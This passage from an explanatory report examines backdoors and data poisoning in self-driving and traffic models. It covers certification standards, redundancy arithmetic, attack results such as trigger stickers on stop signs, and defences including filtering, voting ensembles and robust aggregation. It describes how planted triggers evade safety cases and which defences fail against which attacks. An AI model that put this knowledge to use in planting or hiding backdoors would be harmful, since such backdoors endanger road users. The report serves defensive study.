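The number of questions stays the same as the number of input values grows, but small errors get larger. With $n$ input values, guaranteeing an answer to within $\delta$ requires a model that is normally accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$. For a picture with 10,000 brightness values, the model's normal error must be 200,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the answer. The paper also gives a version for polynomials, where the errors grow much faster.

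A global mitigator produces a whole new model. The paper gives one for functions of yes/no inputs that are "Fourier-heavy". Such a function is a weighted sum of patterns, none of which has a very small weight. Each pattern depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Shallow decision trees are one example of these functions. The mitigator queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from the customer's own labelled data. An attacker can't hide an important pattern without making the model noticeably less accurate, so the new model is essentially the same whatever the attacker did.

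These guarantees hold only if the suspect model is accurate on average, which the customer can check with labelled examples. The correct answers must also come close to one of these kinds of function, with inputs spread evenly over the whole range of possibilities. The customer usually has to assume this. The attacker also mustn't control the data that the mitigator uses, so if a labeller has poisoned the carmaker's data, the global method needs a separate clean set.

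No driving task is known to meet the second condition. Road images aren't spread evenly over all possible images, most of which look like television static. Whether a picture shows a stop sign is also far from a linear function of its brightness values. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that no method of this kind can beat training from scratch for every possible distribution of data. It leaves open whether broader families of distributions common in real-world data would qualify.

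A conventional cruise control comes closer, because its acceleration command is a linear function of its measurements. But the backdoor that Burbano and colleagues planted in one consists of bad gains, which change the command for almost all measurements. The poisoned controller is still linear, so a local mitigator would return the same bad commands.

### Which suppliers and attackers the results cover

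The table applies the 2022 proofs and Kaneko's result to people who might tamper with a transport model.

| Who plants the backdoor | 2022 proofs | Kaneko's result |
|---|---|---|
| A company that trains or publishes the model | Black-box proof covers any model; white-box proof covers only simple networks with random weights | Doesn't apply if the company edits the weights or rigs the random numbers |
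| An author of training software who controls its random numbers | White-box proof, for the same simple networks | Doesn't apply |
| A labeller who writes false labels | Don't apply | Applies if the defender has marked examples |
| An intruder who sends altered weights from a car in federated learning | Don't directly apply, because the intruder controls only part of the training | Doesn't apply, because the attack doesn't work through labels |

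A carmaker that can use a supplier's model only through a remote connection is in the weakest position, because it can't inspect the model for a signature check. Getting the weights would help, but the carmaker still couldn't rule out every backdoor.

The carmaker could also ask the supplier for a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, unless the carmaker supplies them. Producing the proof would take the supplier considerably more work than the training. The proof would also be much less useful to a carmaker that hired the supplier for its expertise, because the supplier would be choosing the training method.

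## What hidden triggers mean for safety engineering and certification

Nobody can prove that a large driving model contains no backdoor, but a manufacturer still has to argue that the car is safe enough to sell. Engineers set out this argument in a safety case, which breaks the claim "this vehicle is acceptably safe on these roads" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a learned component, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists evidence such as data-quality assessments, robustness evaluations and performance figures under varied conditions, but a backdoored model can do well on all of these.

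### Why a trigger fits none of the usual fault types

PAS 8800, ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or output insufficiencies (ISO, 2024).

A memory chip wearing out is a random hardware failure. Engineers can't predict when a particular chip will fail, but they can measure how often chips of that type fail. For the most critical functions, the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure of this kind per 100 million hours.

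Systematic errors are mistakes in design, such as a programmer confusing miles with kilometres. Every copy of the software contains the mistake, so a failure rate means little. ISO 26262 instead requires stricter development methods for more dangerous functions.

A model has an output insufficiency when it doesn't perform well enough even though nothing is broken, for example because it misses pedestrians in low sun. Under ISO 21448, which covers such limits, engineers search for the conditions that cause errors and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard calls these conditions "triggering conditions", although nobody plants them.

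Like a design mistake, a backdoor is present in every car with the same model, but reviews designed to find honest mistakes may miss one that somebody has hidden. A trigger resembles low sun in that it is a condition outside the car that leads to an error, but an attacker can arrange for a trigger to appear at a particular junction at half past eight on a school day.

The usual way of grading hazards does not work for hidden triggers. Under ISO 26262, a hazard's grade depends on how badly it could injure people, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Ordinary traffic contains almost no stop signs with yellow squares on them, so a hazard that depends on one would get a low grade, even though an attacker could make such signs common in an afternoon.

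Because the cars share a model, a backdoor can also cause many more failures at once than a random fault. Suppose a random camera fault affects each car once in a million hours on average. With 100,000 cars on the road, one develops the fault about every ten hours. If 500 cars with a backdoored model pass a sign bearing the trigger in an hour, and the backdoor works 90% of the time, about 450 of them misread the sign.

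*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a partial remedy based on the British specification PAS 11281. In a conventional hazard study, engineers take each function and ask what would happen if its output were missing, late or wrong. The security-informed version adds prompts about deliberate interference and brings security specialists into the team. For a sign reader, the team might ask what would happen if an attacker could choose when every car misreads the same sign. The safety case can then include the attack, but the method doesn't provide a probability for it.

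### Two channels that learnt the same trigger

Engineers often guard against failures by building a function twice. Suppose a car reads signs through two channels, each with its own camera and model, and each channel misreads one sign in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both misread the same sign is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{1000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose both models learnt the same trigger, and each obeys it 90% of the time. The chance that both fail on a triggered sign must lie between two limits:

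$$0.9+0.9-1\ \le\ P(\text{both fail})\ \le\ 0.9$$

Suppose a system reads signs through two channels, and ordinary double failures are a thousand times rarer than single ones. Suppose also that a hidden trigger makes each channel fail on 90% of the signs that carry it. If the channels fail independently, both fail on $0.9^2$, or 81%, of those signs. The figure is 80% if their failures overlap as little as possible, and 90% if they always fail on the same signs. The second channel therefore barely helps against the trigger, even though it protects well against ordinary failures.

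If a share $q$ of all signs carries the trigger, the overall chance of a double failure is about

$$(1-q)\times 10^{-6}+q\times 0.81$$

If one sign in 10,000 carries the trigger, this comes to 82 in a million instead of one in a million. Engineers can't measure $q$ from ordinary driving, because the attacker sets it.

Triggered failures would also be harder for the car to detect. Two channels that err by chance will often give different wrong answers, and the car can treat the disagreement as a warning, but when a trigger fools both channels, they give the same wrong answer. Of the 500 cars passing the sign, about 405 would misread it in both channels without any disagreement, 90 would misread it in only one, and five would read it correctly in both. A manufacturer that collects disagreements could be alerted by those 90 at one junction.

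If the second channel is clean and errs at its normal rate of one in 1,000, both channels fail on only about one triggered sign in 1,100. The sticker may raise the clean channel's error rate somewhat, since stickers can confuse clean models too.

A second channel can learn the same hidden trigger as the first, even if its network design is different. In the lane-detection experiments with traffic cones, four different detectors learnt the same false lane shift from the same poisoned photographs. Two suppliers may also rely on the same labelling contractor, public dataset or downloaded model without knowing it. A safety case that multiplies the two channels' error rates therefore needs provenance records showing that their training data came from separate sources. Separate sources may still not help if one attacker can tamper with both.

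### From a misread sign to a crash

An error in the model affects how the vehicle drives only if the rest of the system doesn't correct it. The best measurements of this come from evasion attacks, which are comparable to poisoning in this respect once the model has made its mistake.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published patches that hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed patched signs on a real road, measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance, and used those rates in a simulated car. The most effective patch hid the sign in 71.2% of cases. But in ten runs at each speed from 25 to 35 mph, none of the patches made the car run a stop sign.

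The patches worked best at long range. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The car also has a tracker, which remembers an object until the detector has missed it several times in a row. In Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the limit is six frames. If the detector misses the sign in a share $m$ of frames, and each miss is independent, the average number of frames before six misses in a row is

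$$\frac{1-m^6}{(1-m)\,m^6}$$

With $m=0.096$, this is about 1.4 million frames, so the car almost certainly keeps track of the sign, but with $m=0.9$ it is about nine. A backdoor that makes a detector miss stop signs in 90% of frames would make this tracker lose the sign in about a second or less, provided the backdoor kept working as the car approached. The poisoning experiments on signs measured success rates on separate photographs, so they don't show how well a trigger works during an approach. Real misses also tend to cluster, which makes losing an object more likely than the formula suggests.

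When the researchers redesigned the stop-sign attacks for the whole vehicle, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. An older attack that hid pedestrians already led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version did so in 82%.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four production car models. One attack worked every time on a particular car, but 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect, partly because many of these cars remember a sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while one that shows a false sign needs to succeed only once.

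If a car remembers every sign it detects and has ten independent chances to detect each one, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign each time hides it on all ten in $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of cases. An attack with a 10% chance of producing a false sign each time succeeds at least once in $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of cases. Remembering signs would therefore hinder a backdoor that makes stop signs disappear, but could help one that turns a 30 sign into an 80, unless a later correct reading replaces the false one.

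The 28 failures are weaker evidence about poisoning. The attackers didn't know the cars' models, so they had to design their stickers on substitute models and hope the stickers would also work on the cars. A poisoner doesn't have this problem, because they have changed the car's own model.

False objects can also make a car brake. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested an attack that corrupts the lidar data cars share with one another. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning that the victim car's reactions changed what it perceived next. The car braked without cause on nine of 12 roads, losing about half its speed in a second. In another test, the attack made a stopped vehicle in the lane appear to be outside it. The car braked late in four of ten cases, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6.

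In closed-loop tests, backdoors have done the most damage where the poisoned component controlled the vehicle almost directly. The congestion controller in *Stop-and-Go* and one of the driving agents in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* each had a trigger that worked every time in simulation. Backdoors in perception have been tested less in this way. *BadDreamer*, for example, illustrates its attack with a collision, but no car drove the planned paths.

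### How much the surveys can settle

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 papers on attacks that made a whole vehicle misbehave. They were selected from 9,748 search results up to January 2024, plus papers found through citations. Eighteen papers tested attacks on cars and three tested attacks on drones, mostly in simulation.

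They list only three attacks carried out during training. One is *Stop-and-Go*. In another, a steering model learnt to turn right when it saw a trigger on a billboard, and the car drove off the road. The third changed the weights of a finished driving agent along with its input images, so it is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning. These cases show that a planted error can change how a vehicle drives, but they are too few to show how often it would.

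The other papers also cannot show how often vehicles avoid failure when a model makes an error. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded attacks with no reported vehicle failure, even if researchers had tested them on a vehicle, so all 21 papers describe successful attacks. The team notes in its taxonomy that hardly anyone has studied why some attacks affect the model but not the vehicle.

The attacks targeted vehicles that combine several kinds of sensor about as often as vehicles that rely on one kind, which weakens the common reassurance that combining sensors protects against attacks. However, almost every attack on combined sensors required full knowledge of the model, which few outsiders have.

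In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers and introduced measures of how exposed a vehicle is to each attack and how severe the result would be. They call for more realistic evaluations and more research on training-time attacks and whole systems, among other areas. It is plausible that errors in poisoned perception models lead to injuries, but there is very little direct evidence of this.

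### Would an attacker bother?

Other safeguards might prevent a crash when a poisoned model makes a mistake. A map may list the correct speed limit, radar may detect a car that the camera missed, and emergency braking may work separately from the learned planner. How well these safeguards work depends on the situation. Maps often lack temporary signs at roadworks, and a map built from a poisoned fleet's sign readings could contain the same mistake.

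The sceptics' better argument is that attackers have little incentive to poison training data when easier attacks are available. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think poisoning is rare in their collection because training data is hard to access, which makes evasion more realistic. UC Irvine's *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* likewise describes physical attacks that need no access to a vehicle's internal systems as the most critical and practical threat. For example, someone who wants to cause a crash at one junction can remove the stop sign instead of poisoning a model's training data.

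Criminals also have more profitable options than poisoning a model, such as ransomware. TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* gives an industry count of 494 publicly reported cyber incidents involving cars and related services in 2025, nearly double the 2024 number. Ransomware accounted for 44% of them, and attackers carried out about 92% remotely. But the main point of exposure in that count was back-end servers and the interfaces that connect them. If such a server stores recordings for training, a ransomware attacker who breaks into it has also reached the training data.

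In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combine the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. They rate uploading manipulated images into a training set as highly feasible, because injection is "easy", but putting a deceptive sticker on a vehicle as only moderately feasible, because the attacker has to get close to it.

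They acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement. This rating is hard to defend for a backdoor triggered by a sticker, because the attacker has to both poison the data and place the sticker, and the whole attack can't be easier than the harder of those two steps. The rating also assumes that outsiders can upload data to the training set, while most practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues said that third parties had no access to theirs. It fits developers who collect images from the public better than those who use only their own recordings.

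Pavlitska and colleagues say low explainability makes safety validation harder and helps stealthy attacks go unnoticed, though they don't consider it directly hazardous.

Poisoning a model makes sense for an attacker who wants many vehicles to fail at a chosen time, or who wants the failure to look like an ordinary recognition error. A hostile state might want that, or an insider with a grievance who already has the necessary access. Most people who want to harm someone on the road would gain nothing from it. The attackers who would are probably few, but engineers writing a safety case can't dismiss them based on crime statistics, which mostly describe people who want money.

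### What current rules ask about training data

Manufacturers face a mixture of voluntary standards and binding rules. Few of them mention poisoned training data directly.

| Rule | Subject | What it asks about training data or poisoning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle cybersecurity | A threat analysis, which can include the training data | Published 2021 |
| ISO 21448 | Unsafe performance limits | A search for conditions that cause errors; cybersecurity threats are out of scope | Published 2022 |
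| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | Safety requirements for datasets; its stated scope doesn't name attacks | Published December 2024; due for revision |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity approval of vehicles | Management of cyber risks, including those from suppliers | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | A safety audit, plus compliance with Regulation 155 | In force since 2021 |
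| EASA's AI work | AI trustworthiness in aviation | Assessment of security risks specific to AI, including risks to datasets | Guidance 2024; formal proposal November 2025 |

PAS 8800 gives data the most attention. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that PAS 8800 shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. A backdoored model could meet such a target.

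According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), PAS 8800 requires developers to generate artificial edge cases that expose gaps in the data and the model, but doesn't specify how they should verify the result. Generated scenes could expose a backdoor, but only if they happened to include the trigger. In February 2026, ISO moved PAS 8800 to stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision. ISO could use the revision to cover deliberate changes to datasets.

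*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) turns the guidance into measurable requirements for collecting, labelling, curating and maintaining data. It also describes the "data flywheel", in which software finds a model's mistakes on the road, sends recordings of them for relabelling, and retrains and redeploys the model. This could help an attacker who stages scenes, because a scene that confuses a car is more likely to be picked for training than an ordinary one. The model's safety case also needs checking again after every retraining.

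UN Regulation 155 has more force than the ISO standards, because countries that apply it won't approve a vehicle type that doesn't meet it. In the EU, it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must show that they manage cyber risks from development until after the vehicles are sold. The threat list adopted with the regulation in 2020 includes attacks on back-end servers and corrupted software updates, but not poisoned training data. Nothing on the list would lead an assessor to ask about a labelling contractor, though they could still do so under the general duty to manage supplier risks.

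The UN's rules on automated driving mostly rely on Regulation 155 to address the problem. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention, and treats compliance with Regulation 155 as evidence that cyberattacks will not undermine the system. A broader regulation for automated driving systems, which the UN scheduled for a vote in June 2026, requires a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. These requirements give an assessor who knows about the risk an opportunity to ask about shared training data.

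*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) warns that existing cybersecurity standards for vehicles may not apply to AI components, and proposes separate AI security audits. Auditors would first rate each threat on a four-level scale, from theory not tied to any application to a weakness that has been exploited in practice. Poisoning of transport models would fall somewhere in the middle, because researchers have studied it in experiments but no one has confirmed an attack.

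### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. A model that a developer downloads and fine-tunes would count as a pre-trained component.

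Article 15 affects cars, aircraft and trains only indirectly. They have their own product laws, which the Act lists in Section B of its Annex I, together with the laws on ship equipment and farm vehicles. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in these products, and Article 15 isn't one of them. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. A carmaker would have a specific duty to deal with poisoning only once the Commission had added one to the vehicle rules.

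In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asked applicants to identify AI-specific security risks that affect safety. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, which draws on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned further work to apply the proposal to particular fields of aviation.

Article 15 can apply directly to traffic control, because the Act separately classes AI safety components used to manage and operate road traffic as high-risk. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products to which the Act applies directly, the new date is 2 August 2028.

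Operators will still have to decide which of their models are safety components. The Act's definition covers a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A model that detects wrong-way drivers on a motorway probably qualifies. One that only times traffic lights may not, if fixed rules always keep conflicting streams of traffic apart and its errors can cause nothing worse than long queues.

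## Cleaning data, training robustly and repairing models

The EU AI Act requires some developers to take measures against poisoned training data but doesn't specify a method. A developer can filter the data before training, train in a way that limits the effect of a few bad examples, or repair the finished model. Most tests of these defences use small public image datasets, a few use traffic signs, and very few use driving data.

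### Filtering by activity inside the network

A developer can clean suspect data by training a first model on it, using that model to find doctored examples, and removing them. The developer then trains the final model on what is left.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presents a method based on the fact that a poisoned model can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the digits, and gives a stop sign with a yellow square the same label because of the square. The difference shows up in the activations of the last hidden layer, the network's internal numbers just before the output. For each label, the method compresses these numbers to a few dimensions and sorts the pictures into two groups by the similarity of their activations.

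The sorting always produces two groups, even when the data is clean, so the developer must work out whether one of them is poison. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisoned pictures landed in a different group from genuine ones more than 99% of the time. An unusually small group is therefore suspicious. One of their three datasets contained US traffic signs cropped from video taken from a moving car, with sticky notes on stop signs as the trigger. A mosaic of the suspicious group showed stop signs with notes on them, all labelled as speed limits. The method needs no trusted data, but it assumes that the attacker controls less than half of any class.

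Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every picture a score instead. Let $r_i$ be the list of activations for picture $i$, $\bar r$ the average for its label, and $v$ the direction in which the activations for that label vary most. The score is

$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A group of poisoned pictures far from the rest pulls $v$ towards itself, so its members get high scores. The developer has to guess the largest number of poisoned pictures a class might contain, and removes one and a half times that many from every class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 250 poisoned pictures gave an attack success rate of about 90%. After filtering and retraining, triggered pictures fooled the model at most one percentage point more often than they fooled a model trained on clean data. If the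 developer guesses 250, the filter deletes 375 pictures from each class, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

The accompanying proof says that the filter works if the averages of the clean and poisoned activations are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ limits how widely each group spreads, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. If that share falls a hundredfold, the groups' averages must be ten times further apart for the guarantee to hold. The filter may still work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't cover them, so it is least useful against attacks that need only a little poison.

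Both methods proved less reliable in later tests. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that activation clustering separates the groups poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering rated many clean sets of pictures as more suspicious than sets containing triggers, although those triggers exploited accidental weaknesses in clean models, not planted backdoors. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found none of its poisoned data in most tests.

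### Rare scenes that look like poison

A filter of this kind removes unusual examples, which a self-driving car needs in its training data. This is mostly not a problem for collections of animal and aeroplane images.

Suppose 5,000 photographs are labelled "speed limit", including 100 of signs half covered in snow and 50 of stop signs with a yellow square. The developer correctly guesses that at most 50 are poisoned and removes the 75 with the highest scores. If snow changes the activations more than the yellow square does, the filter may delete 75 snowy signs and leave all 50 poisoned ones. The resulting model would perform worse in winter and still have the backdoor.

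Chen and colleagues suggest a check that helps in some cases. The developer trains a model without the suspicious group of pictures, then uses it to classify them. If it classifies them as "speed limit", matching their labels, they are probably genuine, and if it classifies most of them as "stop", they are probably poisoned. But a model trained without any snowy signs may misclassify them, so genuine pictures of snowy signs can fail the check too, and the more important they are for training, the more likely this is.

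An engineer who looked at the 75 pictures would see the snow at once. Visual inspection helps much less against clean-label poisoning, where the alteration can be slight. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such pictures. A staged manoeuvre is even harder to spot, because the recording is real and unusual only in that such manoeuvres are rare. Developers also collect rare scenes on purpose, through the "data flywheel" that sends a model's mistakes back for retraining, so an automatic filter for rare scenes could discard much of what the flywheel collected.

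### Filtering by similarity to known poison

A newer method, *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), uses a few examples of actual poison, so it doesn't have to treat everything unusual as suspect. An expert must first label a handful of training pictures as clean or poisoned. The standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 pictures, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

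A separate network, trained on a different picture collection that the attacker hasn't touched, measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between each training picture $i$ and each verified picture $j$. With $g_j=1$ for verified poison and $g_j=0$ for verified clean pictures, the estimated chance that picture $i$ is poisoned is a weighted average:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

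The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE deletes every picture with $\hat g_i\ge 0.5$. Checking 50,000 pictures takes four minutes.

SAGE did best against targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. It found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures on average in every CIFAR-10 setting, and attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It deleted 770 to 995 pictures, between a third and a half of them clean, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 points. A method called EPIC had to discard about 20,000 of the 50,000 pictures to reach the same 5% in one of these tests.

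Backdoors were harder to defend against. The table gives attack success rates for four clean-label backdoors, each with 1% of the training set poisoned. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE uses activations from every layer. Wicked Oddities is a method for choosing which pictures to poison, used here with three different triggers.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
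|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 90% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended pattern | 94% | 94% | 56% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 94% | 94% | 76% | 7% | 34% |
| Clean accuracy across the four | 95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 46–55% | 93–95% |

FLARE stopped the attacks but made the model unusable. SAGE kept the model usable, but a fleet would still have a serious fault if a sticker worked on 27% to 46% of passing cars. Activation clustering beat every other method against Narcissus but did nothing against the other three attacks, so a developer who had tested it only on Narcissus would have badly overestimated it.

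Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE on driving data, on false labels or against attackers who plan for it. SAGE deleted a few hundred clean pictures when they drew the verified clean pictures evenly from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew them at random. A carmaker would therefore probably have to verify clean examples of rare scenes, such as snow, night and roadworks, as well as of each sign, or SAGE might delete clean pictures of those scenes too.

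The harder requirement is having some data confirmed to be poisoned, which a developer who suspects nothing will lack. SAGE is therefore best suited to use after poisoning has been discovered, for example when investigators have traced a failure to two doctored photographs and want to find the rest.

### Fifty models and a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) present a certified defence, which is a training method with a proof that a prediction cannot change if the attacker poisons no more than a stated number of examples. They don't try to find the poisoned examples.

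The developer divides the training set into $k$ parts, assigning each image by a rule that depends only on that image, such as the sum of its pixel values. The developer then trains a separate model on each part, and all $k$ models vote on each new image. Adding or deleting one training image affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote on any new image.

Suppose 50 models classify a sign, and 34 vote "stop", 12 vote "speed limit" and four vote for something else. At worst, each poisoned photograph that an attacker adds turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After ten such photographs the vote is 24 to 22, and "stop" still wins. After 11 it is 23 to 23. If ties count against the defender, the number of additions that cannot change the answer is

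$$\left\lfloor\frac{34-12-1}{2}\right\rfloor=10$$

Altering an existing photograph counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part of the training data and may add the new version to another. The same vote is therefore guaranteed to withstand ten added photographs but only five altered ones.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't also fool cleanly trained models. The guarantee applies to one picture at a time. For a picture of a stop sign with a sticker, it means that the answer is the same as clean training would have given, but that answer could still be wrong if the sticker hides half the sign.

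Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They also tested a version for attackers who can change labels but not pictures, in which every model can learn from all the pictures without labels and only the labels are divided among them. The last column shows how many changes the vote could withstand on at least half of the test signs, counting only signs that it also read correctly.

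| What the attacker can do | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes withstood on half the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete examples | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Add or delete examples | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Change labels only | 50 | 97.1% | 25 |
| Change labels only | 100 | 96.8% | 50 |
| Change labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

With 100 models, each has about 390 photographs from which to learn 43 kinds of sign, and most learn badly. Even with 50, the average model is right only 74% of the time on its own, but voting recovers much of the lost accuracy. The accuracy of 89.2% is below the roughly 95% achieved by the ordinary sign readers that Oygenblik and colleagues trained on German signs, though they used a different type of network.

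Improvements since then have been small. The original method certified 74.2% of signs against ten changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raised this to 76.3% by training 1,600 overlapping models instead of 50. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which adds a second vote between the two leading answers, certified 74.9%.

The label-only version is the most promising for transport because it protects against a dishonest labeller. Someone who changed 176 of the 39,209 labels could not alter the model's answer on half of the signs, and the model would lose little accuracy. The developer must still be able to trust the pictures, and provenance records help with that.

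### Ten photographs against a driving dataset

Twenty changes are 0.05% of the German sign collection. Barni and colleagues altered about 200 of these photographs in their clean-label attack, which would count as 400 changes. A vote among fifty models can never be certified against more than 25 changes, because even a unanimous vote is lost once half of the models have switched. The vote might still resist an attack like Barni's, but the method can't guarantee it.

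The numbers are worse for lane detection. The smallest attack in the experiments with traffic cones used 177 altered images, which count as 354 changes. CULane, one of the two collections involved, has 88,880 training images. Certifying against 354 changes would take at least 708 models, each trained on about 125 of those images, too few for a model to be of much use.

A much larger dataset would allow a higher certificate, because the certificate is a number of examples, not a share of the data. With ten million images, 1,000 models could each train on 10,000, and the highest possible certificate would be about 500 added images. If the amount of poison needed for a driving model stays fixed as the dataset grows, as it did in Souly and colleagues' language models, a bigger dataset helps a defender who uses voting but not an attacker.

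Rare scenes would limit this too. If those ten million images include 100 snow-covered stop signs, at least 900 of the 1,000 models are trained without one. Their votes on a snowy sign would be little better than guesses, so the overall vote would be close or wrong, and the certificate would be tiny or worthless. The car would also have to run all 1,000 models for every sign it encountered, or use a compressed substitute that the proof doesn't cover.

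### Averaging the cars' updates more carefully

In federated learning, the server receives model updates from the cars but not their recordings, so it cannot filter or divide the recordings. It can only protect the model through the way it combines the updates. Methods that limit the influence of extreme updates are called robust aggregation. Suppose five cars propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50 to the same weight. The average is just over 10, almost entirely because of the last car. The median, or middle value, is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the last car had sent five million.

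Robust aggregation methods, such as taking the median of the updates, assume that most participants are honest and have similar data. The assumption of similar data is doubtful for cars. If four cars drive in Spain and one in northern Norway, the Norwegian car's update may look extreme because it has learnt about snow, and the median will discard what it learnt. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists robust aggregation among the safeguards that federated training needs, but also describes attacks that spread a backdoor across several participants so that no single update stands out. The survey covers computer vision in general and doesn't settle how many hijacked cars a fleet could tolerate.

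### Augmentation can spread the poison

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered or artificial copies. Developers use it to make models more accurate, and some researchers have suggested that it also dilutes poisoned data. For example, a random crop may cut the sticker out of a picture, and a generator that learns to imitate the training set should mostly reproduce its common features, which are clean.

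In July 2026, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues tested the second idea on 3D point clouds, the kind of data that lidar produces. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, they trained a classifier to tell two kinds of object apart, using 1,500 examples of each. They poisoned up to 40% of the examples of one kind by deleting a random half of the points in each, leaving the labels correct. In one version of the experiment, the classifier learnt directly from this data. In the other, a generator learnt from the data first, and the classifier learnt from the generator's output.

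The generator made things worse at every poisoning rate for which they give both results:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success without generator | Attack success with generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

These rates understate the effect on the poisoned kind of object, because Lazrag and colleagues divide the additional missed objects by all 600 test objects, and only 300 of those were of that kind. At 40% poisoning, the classifier missed about an additional 35% of those 300 objects with the generator and about an additional 12% without it.

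This is probably because the generator learns one general representation of the object. If 40% of its examples have lost half their points, the loss can affect everything it produces, whereas a classifier trained on the original data still has 60% of its examples intact. The experiment also replaced the real examples of the poisoned kind of object with artificial ones. Developers usually add artificial examples to real ones, which might do less harm.

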